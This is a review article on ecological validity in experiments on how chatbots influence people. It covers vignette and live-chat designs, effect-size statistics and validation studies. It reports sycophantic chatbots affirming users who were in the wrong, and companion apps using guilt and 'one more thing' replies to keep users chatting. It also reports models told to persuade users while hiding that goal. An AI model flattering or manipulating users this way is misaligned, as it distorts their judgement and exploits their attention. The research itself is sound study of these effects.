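# Ecological validity in preregistered experiments on how chatbots influence people

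## What these experiments measure and what ecological validity means

AI influence is a change in a person's beliefs, intentions or actions that an AI system causes by what it says. These systems are mostly chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that around a quarter of people say they use AI for emotional support. Psychologists and computer scientists study how such conversations affect people, and they rely mainly on experiments to separate cause from coincidence.

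The experiments come in three main designs. In a vignette study, participants read a described situation and a ready-made chatbot reply, and answer as if the situation were their own and the reply were addressed to them. In a researcher-set conversation, they chat with a chatbot live, but the researcher fixes the topic, the chatbot's goal or its exact lines. In an own-problem conversation, they discuss a real matter from their own lives with the chatbot. The designs differ mostly in ecological validity, which commonly means how far a study's situations, tasks and measures resemble the real settings its conclusions are about. Someone who reads about an invented quarrel for a small fee is in a different position from someone who types out her own quarrel because she wants help. How much that difference changes the results is the main open question about these experiments.

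### A typical experiment, step by step

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm the user more than is warranted. One of their experiments, with 800 participants, followed the same steps as most others in the field.

Researchers often recruit participants through a website such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Cheng and colleagues kept people who could recall a conflict from their own lives similar to at least one of four examples. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, which they had modified to endorse what users had done, or to one they had modified not to. Participants discussed their conflict for eight rounds, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or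 otherwise repair things. On average, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends than the other group did.

Why does comparing averages reveal a cause? Each participant has two possible answers: the one she would give after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, $Y(1)$, and the one she would give after talking to the other, $Y(0)$. The gap between them is the effect on her. Nobody can observe it, because she has only one of the two conversations. The mean of these gaps over all $N$ participants is the average treatment effect:

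$$\text{ATE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right]$$

Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this quantity. The groups then differ systematically only in their chatbot, so one group's average can stand in for what the other group would have answered with the first group's chatbot. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) explain in *External Validity* that random assignment helps to approximate these missing answers, and does so better as the sample grows.

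Each result is a difference between two conditions, the second of which is called the comparator. If people score one point higher after using a flattering chatbot than after using a critical one, the flattering chatbot could have raised scores, the critical one could have lowered them, or both. Researchers need another group, with a neutral chatbot or none, to distinguish these explanations. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If half the participants become more generous and half less, the average treatment effect (ATE) may be zero.

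A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 200 people talk to each chatbot. The first group's average rating is 5.0 and the second's is 4.4, so the estimated effect is 0.6 points. Within each group the ratings have a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average, of 1.5. Another 400 people would have produced a slightly different gap, and the standard error measures how much such gaps vary from sample to sample:

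$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{200}+\frac{1.5^2}{200}}=0.15$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 0.89, which is 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. With only 50 people per group, the same averages would give an interval from 0.01 to 1.19, which is compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one.

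Researchers cannot directly compare points on a rating scale with pounds or minutes, so they also divide the difference by the standard deviation. This gives the standardized effect size, *d*, which is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 in the example. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that the average member of the first group scores higher than about 66% of the second. As a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

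Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both how participants rated their advisor and how much they gave to charity. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after advice from ChatGPT-5.5, from another participant or from nobody. They rated the AI advisor as more rational than the human one (*d* = 0.98). Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice (95% interval £21.90 to £29.70), £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice (£26.20 to £34.50), and the differences were not statistically significant. A fairly large drop in giving remains possible, because the interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice, calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more.

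### Preregistration

If researchers measure ten independent outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold for significance is still about 40%. A researcher who then reports that outcome as the one she had expected all along may be sincere. *The preregistration revolution* attributes this confusion of predictions with explanations people make up after seeing the results to ordinary hindsight bias.

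The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size and analyses before they see the data. Readers can then tell planned tests from later ideas. Maier and colleagues, for instance, preregistered their comparison of donations and marked an additional statistical analysis as unplanned.

Preregistration helps prevent researchers from choosing which results to report after seeing the data, provided that they keep to their plan. It does not make an experiment realistic. A team can fix every detail of its analysis in advance and still ask participants to imagine a quarrel with a fictional friend. Whether the results apply to ordinary chatbot use is a separate question.

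### Two meanings of one term

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" to describe how well a cue predicts something that people or animals cannot perceive directly. The term did not originally refer to realism. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing a stranger's age from cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age across many people. In this original sense, the ecological validity of a chatbot's confident tone is how well the tone predicts that the answer is right, which could be measured without an experiment on users.

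Cheng and colleagues use the term in its common sense when they call their live study "more ecologically valid" than their vignette study. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, traced the change of meaning to the mid-1970s and called it "bad science" to give an established term a new meaning without reference to the old one. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) added that people who asked for ecological validity actually wanted another of Brunswik's ideas, the representative design of experiments, but had lost the reasoning behind it and so appealed to a vague "real world" instead. The abstract of *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* argues that both uses are legitimate, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

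Hammond lost the dispute over the term "ecological validity", but his complaint about vagueness still holds. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, found that researchers seldom explain which definition they use or how they judged a study against it. They recommend naming the specific context researchers are interested in, which for chatbots might be "adults asking a general-purpose assistant about a conflict at work".

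They also cite a subtler definition from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who considered an experiment ecologically valid if participants experience the situation the investigator assumes they experience. Maier and colleagues' study shows why this is worth checking. The researchers truthfully told participants that they would chat with a human, but only 64% of those seeking advice believed it afterwards. The donation results did not change when the researchers reran the main analyses on only the participants who believed it.

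### Sampling situations as well as people

Representative design starts from the rule that researchers may generalize only to what they have sampled. Psychologists apply this rule to people, and Brunswik accused them of a double standard for not applying it to situations too. *Keep it real* quotes his comparison: "situational instances in an ecology are analogous to individuals in a population." Hammond's favourite examples come from studies of how people judge one another. In one 1977 study, 118 participants rated a single person, so the study had a decent sample of judges but only one person being judged. In 1920, Edward Thorndike had used 8 judges to rate 137 people.

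Chatbot experiments often test many people on few decisions and few chatbots. Maier and colleagues analysed data from 572 people, but all of them faced one decision about one charity, with AI advice from one model. The confidence intervals around the donations reflect chance variation in which people were sampled. Recruiting more participants would not make the intervals cover the uncertainty about other decisions or other chatbots.

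Hammond answered the objection that nobody can draw a random sample of situations by arguing that recordings and simulations were making this easier. For example, researchers could test weather forecasters on replayed radar images. Chatbot researchers are unusually well placed to do this because companies hold records of real conversations. Researchers could sample from those records or reweight their results to match them.

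### Ecological validity and external validity

External validity concerns whether a causal result holds beyond the study. Findley and colleagues divide it into mechanisms, settings, treatments, outcomes, units (usually people) and time. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), randomization ensures only internal validity, meaning a sound conclusion about the people studied, while external validity depends on how the researchers sampled them.

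Ecological validity is how closely a study resembles real life, and a study can have a lot of it without its result holding elsewhere. An experiment on people's own problems, in their usual app, would be very lifelike, but if it covered only one city and one version of a chatbot in one month, its result might not hold after the next software update. Results from artificial tasks sometimes do generalize, when the task isolates a mechanism that works the same way everywhere. Resemblance gives some reason to expect a result to generalize, but confirming that it does requires testing it in other settings.

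The chapter *Validity* notes that external validity can refer to the causal connection alone or also to the size of the average effect. The size is less likely to carry over to a new setting. For example, experiments on stereotype threat test the idea that reminding people of a bad stereotype about their group lowers their test scores. According to *unjustified generalization*, the effects appear to shrink as the experiments come to resemble real high-stakes tests.

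### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Some psychologists reply that they never meant to generalize to everyday life. The psychologist Douglas Mook made the best-known case for this position in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He argued that an experimenter may be testing what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can happen, however rarely.

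Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, supports this with the example of a wet freeway, which one person attributes to rain and another to somebody washing the road. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are better evidence for rain than wet streets in a nearby town, even though the streets look much more like the freeway. Chow contrasts this with a fertilizer trial meant to guide farmers, where the soil and seed do have to represent those on the farms.

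Chatbot researchers ask both kinds of question. Some ask whether an affirming reply can make people surer that they were right, and whether it does so by drawing attention away from the other person in the quarrel. An artificial experiment can answer these questions, and Mook's defence applies. But how often sycophancy stops ordinary users from apologising, or how many friendships it ends, is a fertilizer question. A paper that goes from showing what can happen to warning about society can no longer rely on Mook's defence. The defence is also weaker for null results, because an artificial experiment that finds an effect shows that the effect is possible, while one that finds nothing leaves open that it appears when people care about the outcome.

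Mook added that artificiality can sometimes strengthen a generalization, since an effect that appears even under unfavourable conditions looks robust. But artificial studies may also overestimate effects. In Cheng and colleagues' vignette experiment, sycophancy raised ratings of being in the right by about two points, twice as much as in their live conversations. The two experiments differed in more than realism, but they give no reason to treat a vignette result as a minimum.

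### Five dimensions of realism

A study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another, so a single label for the whole study hides too much. Holleman and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that separates the stimuli, the task or response, and the research context. For chatbot experiments, a finer division into five dimensions is more useful.

| Dimension | Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | Maier and colleagues |
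|---|---|---|
| The problem | A past conflict of the participant's own | Splitting a possible £97 prize with a charity |
| The exchange | Live chat of eight rounds | Live chat, about four minutes on average with the AI |
| The chatbot | A model modified to be sycophantic or not | ChatGPT-5.5, with instructions to stay on the topic |
| The outcome | Ratings and stated intentions | A decision that the researchers carry out if the participant wins |
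| The reason for taking part | Joining a study | Joining a paid study |

The problem a participant discusses with the chatbot may be invented, set by the researcher, or the participant's own. A real problem may still be old, or it may be mild because the researchers avoided distressing topics, as Cheng and colleagues did.

The exchange with the chatbot ranges from a single reply on a page to a conversation that users steer and end as they like. Its format can change what the chatbot does as well as what the person feels. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries. When it suggested an amount in live conversations, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

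A chatbot in an experiment is realistic if it resembles the products people use, including their usual instructions and behavior. Modifying a model gives researchers control, but they then need to compare the modified model with commercial chatbots. Cheng and colleagues did this and found that their sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models.

Outcomes range from ratings to intentions to behaviour. Maier and colleagues' results are a good reason to distinguish between these, because people strongly preferred the AI's advice but there was little sign that it changed what they did with their money.

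People's reason for talking to a chatbot is a dimension of ecological validity that is easy to overlook. Ordinary users open a chatbot because they want something from it, whereas participants come for a study and are randomly assigned what they talk to. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Only the people who had said they preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Without the preference question, the experiments would have averaged over both groups, and the average would have depended on how many people of each kind signed up.

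## Vignette studies: reading a chatbot's reply to an imagined problem

In a vignette study, participants only read and don't talk to a chatbot. Social scientists have used written vignettes for decades to study how people judge job applicants, immigrants or political candidates. Chatbot researchers, who often show participants screenshots of a conversation, adopted the method largely for practical reasons. Schuetzler, Grimshaw and Giboney explained in a 2024 research plan that even a simple chatbot used to take extensive programming, but language models have cut the work from months to hours.

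The journal version of Cheng and colleagues' paper on sycophancy (*Science*, March 2026) includes two vignette experiments, Studies 2a and 2b, which show the strengths and weaknesses of the design.

### Four quarrels and sixteen replies

The dilemmas came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked four posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, had judged that they were not. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a mother berates her sister for asking a 16-year-old niece to cook dinner. In the third, a 15-year-old girl announces in front of her mother's relatives that her aunt is the one who raised her.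 In the last, someone who has married into money gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, which infuriates the girl's mother, who had spent less.

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o's original responses to each post as the affirming replies. For the critical replies, they had GPT-4o rewrite its response to reach the opposite verdict, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping its own style. They then had it reword every reply in the tone of a close friend. With two verdicts, two tones and four dilemmas, this produced sixteen texts. In the pregnancy dilemma, one affirming reply praises the husband for trying to be considerate, while the critical version says, "Your actions were poorly thought out."

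The two verdicts therefore come with different reasons, one set from the model and the other from a Reddit user. Because the experiment compares whole replies, it cannot separate the effect of hearing "you're not in the wrong" from the effect of the arguments that follow. The comparison is fair if the question is about sycophantic advice as people receive it, since real chatbots also give reasons.

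In Study 2a, 804 people in the United States each read one dilemma and one reply. They wrote a few sentences about the reply, then a message to the other person in the quarrel explaining why they themselves were in the right or in the wrong. After writing both, they rated how right their behaviour had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three ratings into one score. Participants also rated the quality of the reply, how much they trusted its source, and how likely they were to return to that source with similar questions.

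Study 2a had a 2 × 2 design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, varying the reply's verdict (affirming or critical) and its tone (warm or machine-like). Study 2b, with 801 people, used only the machine-like texts and varied the supposed source instead of the tone. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, although GPT-4o had produced every reply. In a 2 × 2 design, every participant provides data on both factors, and researchers can also test whether one factor changes the effect of the other.

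### Large effects of the verdict, none detected for tone or source

The table gives the estimated effect of reading an affirming reply instead of a critical one, in points on the 7-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Felt rightness | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
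| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |

These differences are large. The published percentages imply that participants' average rating of how right they felt in Study 2a was about 3.3 after a critical reply and 5.3 after an affirming one, on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Nobody read a neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism lowering the ratings.

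The messages participants wrote to the other person showed the same pattern. In an analysis they marked as exploratory, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box, though nobody was going to receive it.

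To test whether tone mattered, the researchers fitted a regression. Let $S$ be 1 for an affirming reply and 0 for a critical one, and let $W$ be 1 for a warm tone and 0 for a machine-like one:

$$\text{rating}=\beta_0+\beta_1S+\beta_2W+\beta_3(S\times W)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of affirmation when the tone is machine-like, $\beta_2$ is the effect of warmth when the reply is critical, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation between individuals. The interaction, $\beta_3$, is how much a warm tone changes the effect of affirmation. For felt rightness, Cheng and colleagues estimated $\beta_3$ at −0.07 (−0.51 to 0.38), so affirmation raised ratings by 2.07 points in a machine-like tone and by 2.00 in a warm one. For willingness to repair, $\beta_3$ was −0.21 (−0.65 to 0.22). Warmth had no significant effect of its own on either outcome.

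Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to work as a remedy. That seems reasonable for felt rightness, where the interval rules out any change larger than about half a point in a two-point effect. The evidence is weaker for repair. A warm tone could have deepened the loss of willingness to repair by as much as 0.65 points, half the original effect, without the difference reaching significance. The interaction $\beta_3$ is hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences, which makes its interval about 1.4 times as wide as the one for $\beta_1$.

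Study 2b gave a similar null result for the supposed source, with the verdict swaying participants about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a human. This result was more surprising because participants who believed that a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher (0.30 to 0.99) and the adviser's moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher (0.71 to 1.47). Since people can rate a source lower and still follow it, a study that measures only trust, or only how human a chatbot seems, may be a poor guide to AI influence.

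In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues also found stronger effects among participants who considered the adviser more objective. But they did not randomly assign this perception, and people may well call an adviser objective because they have already accepted the advice.

The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. Study 2b reused texts from Study 2a with only small changes to the procedure, but its effect on felt rightness was half a point smaller. That difference is somewhat larger than chance usually produces, since its interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.1 to 1.0.

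### Control, cost and safety

The main advantage of a vignette is that everyone in a group reads the same words. Live chatbots give each participant a different conversation, so a warm chatbot may also make different arguments from a cold one. With fixed texts, researchers can change the tone while keeping the arguments roughly constant, or change only the label. Critics can also read all sixteen replies and judge whether the critical ones are unduly harsh.

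Vignettes are also cheap. Cheng and colleagues paid participants in Study 2a $2.50 for a 12-minute survey, or about $2,000 for the whole sample, and excluded only 28 of 832 recruits, all for failing an attention check. In their live experiment, they had to turn away more than half of their recruits because those people could not recall a suitable conflict. But part of the cost advantage is disappearing, because researchers can now use a free tool to put a customised chatbot into a survey without writing code. Becker, de Jong and colleagues describe the tool in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*. They argue that researchers in their field still rely too much on imagined scenarios, which offer precise control but low external validity.

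Vignettes are easier to justify when live advice could hurt someone. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied whether people in India would accept medical advice that follows clinical guidelines but departs from what local doctors tend to prescribe. They showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of WhatsApp conversations between a patient and a chatbot. Both chatbots gave the correct diagnosis, but one recommended treatment in line with the guidelines, while the other recommended unnecessary antibiotics for a cold, an unsuitable antidiarrhoeal drug for a toddler, or an injection for a tension headache. Most participants preferred the chatbot that overprescribed.

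Raghunath and colleagues then added a sentence of explanation to the sound advice, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Preferences among another 100 people shifted towards the chatbot that gave this advice. The researchers recruited this second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not, which weakens the comparison. In a live version of the study, a chatbot would give the parents of a sick toddler bad advice to see whether they took it, which an ethics board would be very unlikely to allow.

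Similarly, no participant in the quarrel studies risked a real friendship by trusting a chatbot that the researchers had chosen for its bias.

### What an imagined quarrel leaves out

Participants in Study 2a were about 38 years old on average, and some had to answer as a 15-year-old girl who had hurt her mother at a birthday dinner. They had never met the mother and would not have to face her the next weekend. Their answers were estimates of how right they would feel, made in a few minutes from one paragraph.

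Cheng and colleagues assume that participants put themselves in the place of someone in a quarrel, and by Bronfenbrenner's standard the vignettes are ecologically valid only if participants do so. It seems at least as likely that many of them judged the dilemma as a juror would, after reading one opinion on it. A juror has no pride to protect and no grievance against the other person, so an affirming or a critical reply might easily sway him. People in a real quarrel usually already have a settled view of it. They may dismiss criticism that would have persuaded a juror, or feel so sure of themselves that affirmation adds little. They may also want reassurance so badly that affirmation affects them more. We cannot tell from the vignettes which of these happens.

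People who read a vignette cannot reply to the chatbot. When a chatbot tells a real user that he was insensitive, he can object, add for example that his brother had promised to keep a secret, and see whether the chatbot changes its answer. He also writes the account himself and can leave out whatever makes him look bad, whereas a vignette is a fixed account written by a stranger.

Studies 2a and 2b used dilemmas from posts on which the forum and GPT-4o disagreed. This makes sense for a study of unwarranted affirmation, but it also selects quarrels in which the poster has a plausible defence, because GPT-4o had already produced one. Affirmation may have less effect on people whose conduct is harder to excuse. The selection also means that the two studies don't measure how common unwarranted affirmation is. Cheng and colleagues measured that separately, using 2,000 posts in which the forum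 had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Brunswik's complaint about sampling people but not situations applies here too, since 1,605 people judged only four quarrels. The situation clearly made a difference in Study 2a, where participants' ratings of how much they were in the right were about half a point lower in two of the dilemmas than in the first. The effect of affirmation held up when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but four dilemmas are a small sample from which to generalise to the quarrels that people bring to chatbots.

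### Reading about a chatbot and using one

*Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats by running the same manipulation in both. In an experiment with eight groups, some participants viewed a vignette of a chatbot conversation and others chatted with the bot themselves. The researchers varied cues that might make the chatbot seem human, such as a human name and a typing indicator. These cues made the chatbot seem significantly more human to participants who viewed the vignette, but had no detectable effect on how human it seemed to those who chatted with it.

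A likely explanation is that readers have little other information. If a screenshot shows a chatbot called Emma, the name is one of the few clues to what Emma is like. Someone who has exchanged several messages with her has better evidence and relies less on the name.

Schuetzler and colleagues see this as initial evidence that vignette results may not carry over to real conversations. It is less clear how far this counts against the vignettes of Cheng and colleagues. Schuetzler and colleagues measured a perception of the chatbot, and Study 2b showed that perceptions of an adviser can change without any change in the adviser's influence. The manipulation was also a surface detail, whereas the verdict is the main content of a piece of advice and should be harder to overlook in a live chat. Finally, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves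 show that the groups differ, so researchers have to test the difference directly.

The result may lend some support to one of the null findings. If vignettes exaggerate surface cues, a warm tone was unusually likely to affect felt rightness in Study 2a, yet it made no detectable difference. This applies to a single reply, and warmth over weeks of conversation could have a different effect.

### Vignettes checked against real votes

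An older test in political science gave more favourable results for vignettes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let citizens vote by secret ballot on individual immigrants' applications for naturalisation. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recognised that these votes closely resembled a vignette experiment with real consequences. In a 2014 survey, they asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to decide on invented applicants, who varied in seven characteristics that closely matched those on the leaflets, including origin, education and language skills.

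In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail than comparable applicants from the Netherlands. To check whether a survey could reproduce this penalty and about 20 other effects, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five formats. Some respondents saw one applicant at a time and others saw two, described either in a paragraph of prose (a vignette) or in a table like a CV (a conjoint design).

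| What respondents saw | Average miss, in percentage points | Largest miss | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, prose | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants, table, had to choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant, prose | 4 | 17 | 72% |

When the survey showed two applicants side by side in a table, it reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. This is impressive because more than ten years had passed and respondents had an obvious reason to hide prejudice from a researcher. The version written as a single paragraph of prose looked most like the real leaflets, but none of its estimated effects of origin differed significantly from zero, so it failed to reproduce the main finding.

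Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired formats worked better because they made people pay attention. Respondents who saw two applicants spent about 60% more time on the task, without complaining more about its length or difficulty. Many of those who saw one applicant at a time accepted everybody, which pushes every estimated effect towards zero. The choice of respondents mattered even more. When the researchers gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared and the largest miss grew to 28 points.

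The survey also recovered effects much better than overall levels. Even the best format predicted that 21% of the real applicants would fail, when 37% did. For the same reason, the 75% and 50% of participants who apologised in their messages to imaginary relatives are not reliable forecasts of how many people would apologise in real life.

The Swiss vignettes matched the real situation more closely than chatbot vignettes do. The real voters also judged strangers from a few lines of text, so the survey left out little except the consequences. The respondents came from the population that had cast the real votes, and the main analysis kept only those who said they had taken part. In chatbot vignette studies, participants read about somebody else's quarrel, which is quite different from consulting a chatbot about their own, and paid survey-takers may not resemble the people who seek such advice.

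Inattention hid real effects in the Swiss survey, because uninterested respondents could get through it by accepting everyone, but it may have inflated the effect in Study 2a. Participants there rated how right they had been just after reading a reply that opened by saying whether they were in the wrong, so the easiest answer for an uninterested participant was to repeat that verdict. Cheng and colleagues screened out people who failed an attention check and required everyone to write about the dilemma, but participants can pass the check and write something without forming their own view.

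### From stated intentions to actions

The Swiss researchers compared a survey with votes that other people, or the same people years earlier, had cast in secret. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared what individuals said they would do with what those same individuals later did. In 2022, they asked 1,000 Hungarians how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to donate their social media data to various imaginary research projects. Nine months later, they invited the same people to donate to a real project. Of the 769 still reachable and eligible, 62% consented and 21% handed over their data.

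The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so the two shared about 8% of their variation. Attitudes were more closely associated with stated willingness, and demographic characteristics with actual donation. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe the wider research as mixed, with some vignette studies matching behaviour well and others poorly. They point to a theory that intentions predict an action less well when it is risky or partly outside a person's control.

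Donating data meant downloading and uploading files and filling in a long questionnaire, and that tedium probably widened the gap. Apologising is quicker but can be harder in other ways, since it means admitting fault to someone who may not accept the apology. Studies 2a and 2b give good evidence that an affirming reply lowers people's stated willingness to apologise in an imagined quarrel, but much weaker evidence about how many real apologies such replies prevent.

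## Conversations on topics or scripts set by the researcher

Experiments that let participants reply to the chatbot are closer to ordinary use than vignettes, but each participant then receives a slightly different treatment. Researchers limit this variation by fixing part of the conversation in advance. Some write every line the chatbot will say, some write a single message, and others set only the topic and the chatbot's goal.

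### Every line written in advance

Suppose researchers want to know whether people forgive a chatbot's mistake more readily if it apologises. Participants ask it to find them a train, and it offers one on the wrong day. It then corrects the error, apologising to one group but not the other. Everything else it says is the same for both groups.

Simple software struggles to follow such a script because it has to understand what a participant has typed before it can pick the right line. Researchers can avoid this problem with a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which an assistant in another room chooses and sends replies from the script while the participant believes that she is chatting with a machine.

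A script gives researchers almost as much control as a vignette and lets participants type their own messages, but it covers only what its writers expected. If a participant asks why the chatbot got the date wrong, the next line has to fit that question and many others, so scripted replies tend to be bland. When a hidden assistant picks the lines, he also adds variation, because he judges which line fits and may know what result the researchers hope for. A scripted chatbot also resembles an old customer-service bot more than ChatGPT, which responds to whatever people type.

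### One fixed message in a free conversation

A less restrictive approach is to let the chatbot talk freely and fix only the message under study. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used this approach in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* to study what happens when people try to say goodbye to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner.

The researchers first collected replies from real products. GPT-4o played the user on six companion apps, chatted for four rounds and said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something interesting to come. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

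In a preregistered experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then prompted them to send one of three goodbye messages. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Further seconds in the chat (average) |
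|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Begs the user to stay, saying it exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat significantly longer than the neutral one. Everyone had a different conversation with Jessie, but the fixed replies were randomly assigned, so only they can explain differences larger than chance would produce. The study also measured actual behavior, which few vignette studies can do.

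De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, but the ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a reply that closes the conversation. Someone who hears that there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. People who received that kind of reply wrote about five words per message and stayed for little more than a minute and a half. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. The replies delayed people's departure, but there is little sign that they drew people back into a real conversation.

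The researchers also scripted the participant's side of the goodbye, the moment they were studying. In three sets of earlier conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, although goodbyes were more common in long conversations. Users who say goodbye unprompted may be unusually polite to their companion chatbot and so easier to keep in the conversation. But they also leave because they have something else to do, whereas participants left because a timer had run out. It is unclear which difference matters more.

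In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, so the tactic doesn't need much of a relationship. But both conversations were very short compared with months of daily use, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to guilt might work better on people with a closer bond to the chatbot.

The researchers also showed the same five manipulative replies to 1,137 new people in a vignette about an invented company. Readers rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The reply in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm raised readers' stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, but "one more thing" did not raise it. From the vignette alone, the researchers might have dismissed "one more thing" as fairly harmless, even though it was the tactic that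 kept people longest. Readers of the vignette could not show their curiosity by asking what the one more thing was.

### A set topic and a set goal

In the loosest of the three designs, researchers choose the topic, give the chatbot a goal and let it write its own messages. The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reported three preregistered experiments on political opinions. The team, based partly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific. Many took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

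Each participant received a political statement at random, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated it on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to win the user over to the statement, or to strengthen the user's support if they already agreed, and not to reveal this goal. They also randomly varied its strategy, such as presenting facts, telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or listening first and arguing later. Participants had to complete at least two rounds and could complete up to ten. Afterwards they rated the statement again.

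In the control group, nearly everyone chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home. This is a good comparison because both groups answered the same questions twice and spent time with a chatbot, so any difference between them comes from the attempt to persuade.

To estimate the effect, the researchers compared the groups' final ratings while adjusting for the initial ones:

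$$\text{after}_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\gamma\,\text{before}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 for people whom the chatbot tried to persuade and 0 for the control group, and $\tau$ is the persuasive effect. The adjustment makes the estimate much more precise, because people's earlier opinions predict most of the variation in their later ones. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard error shrinks by 40%, which would otherwise require nearly three times as many participants.

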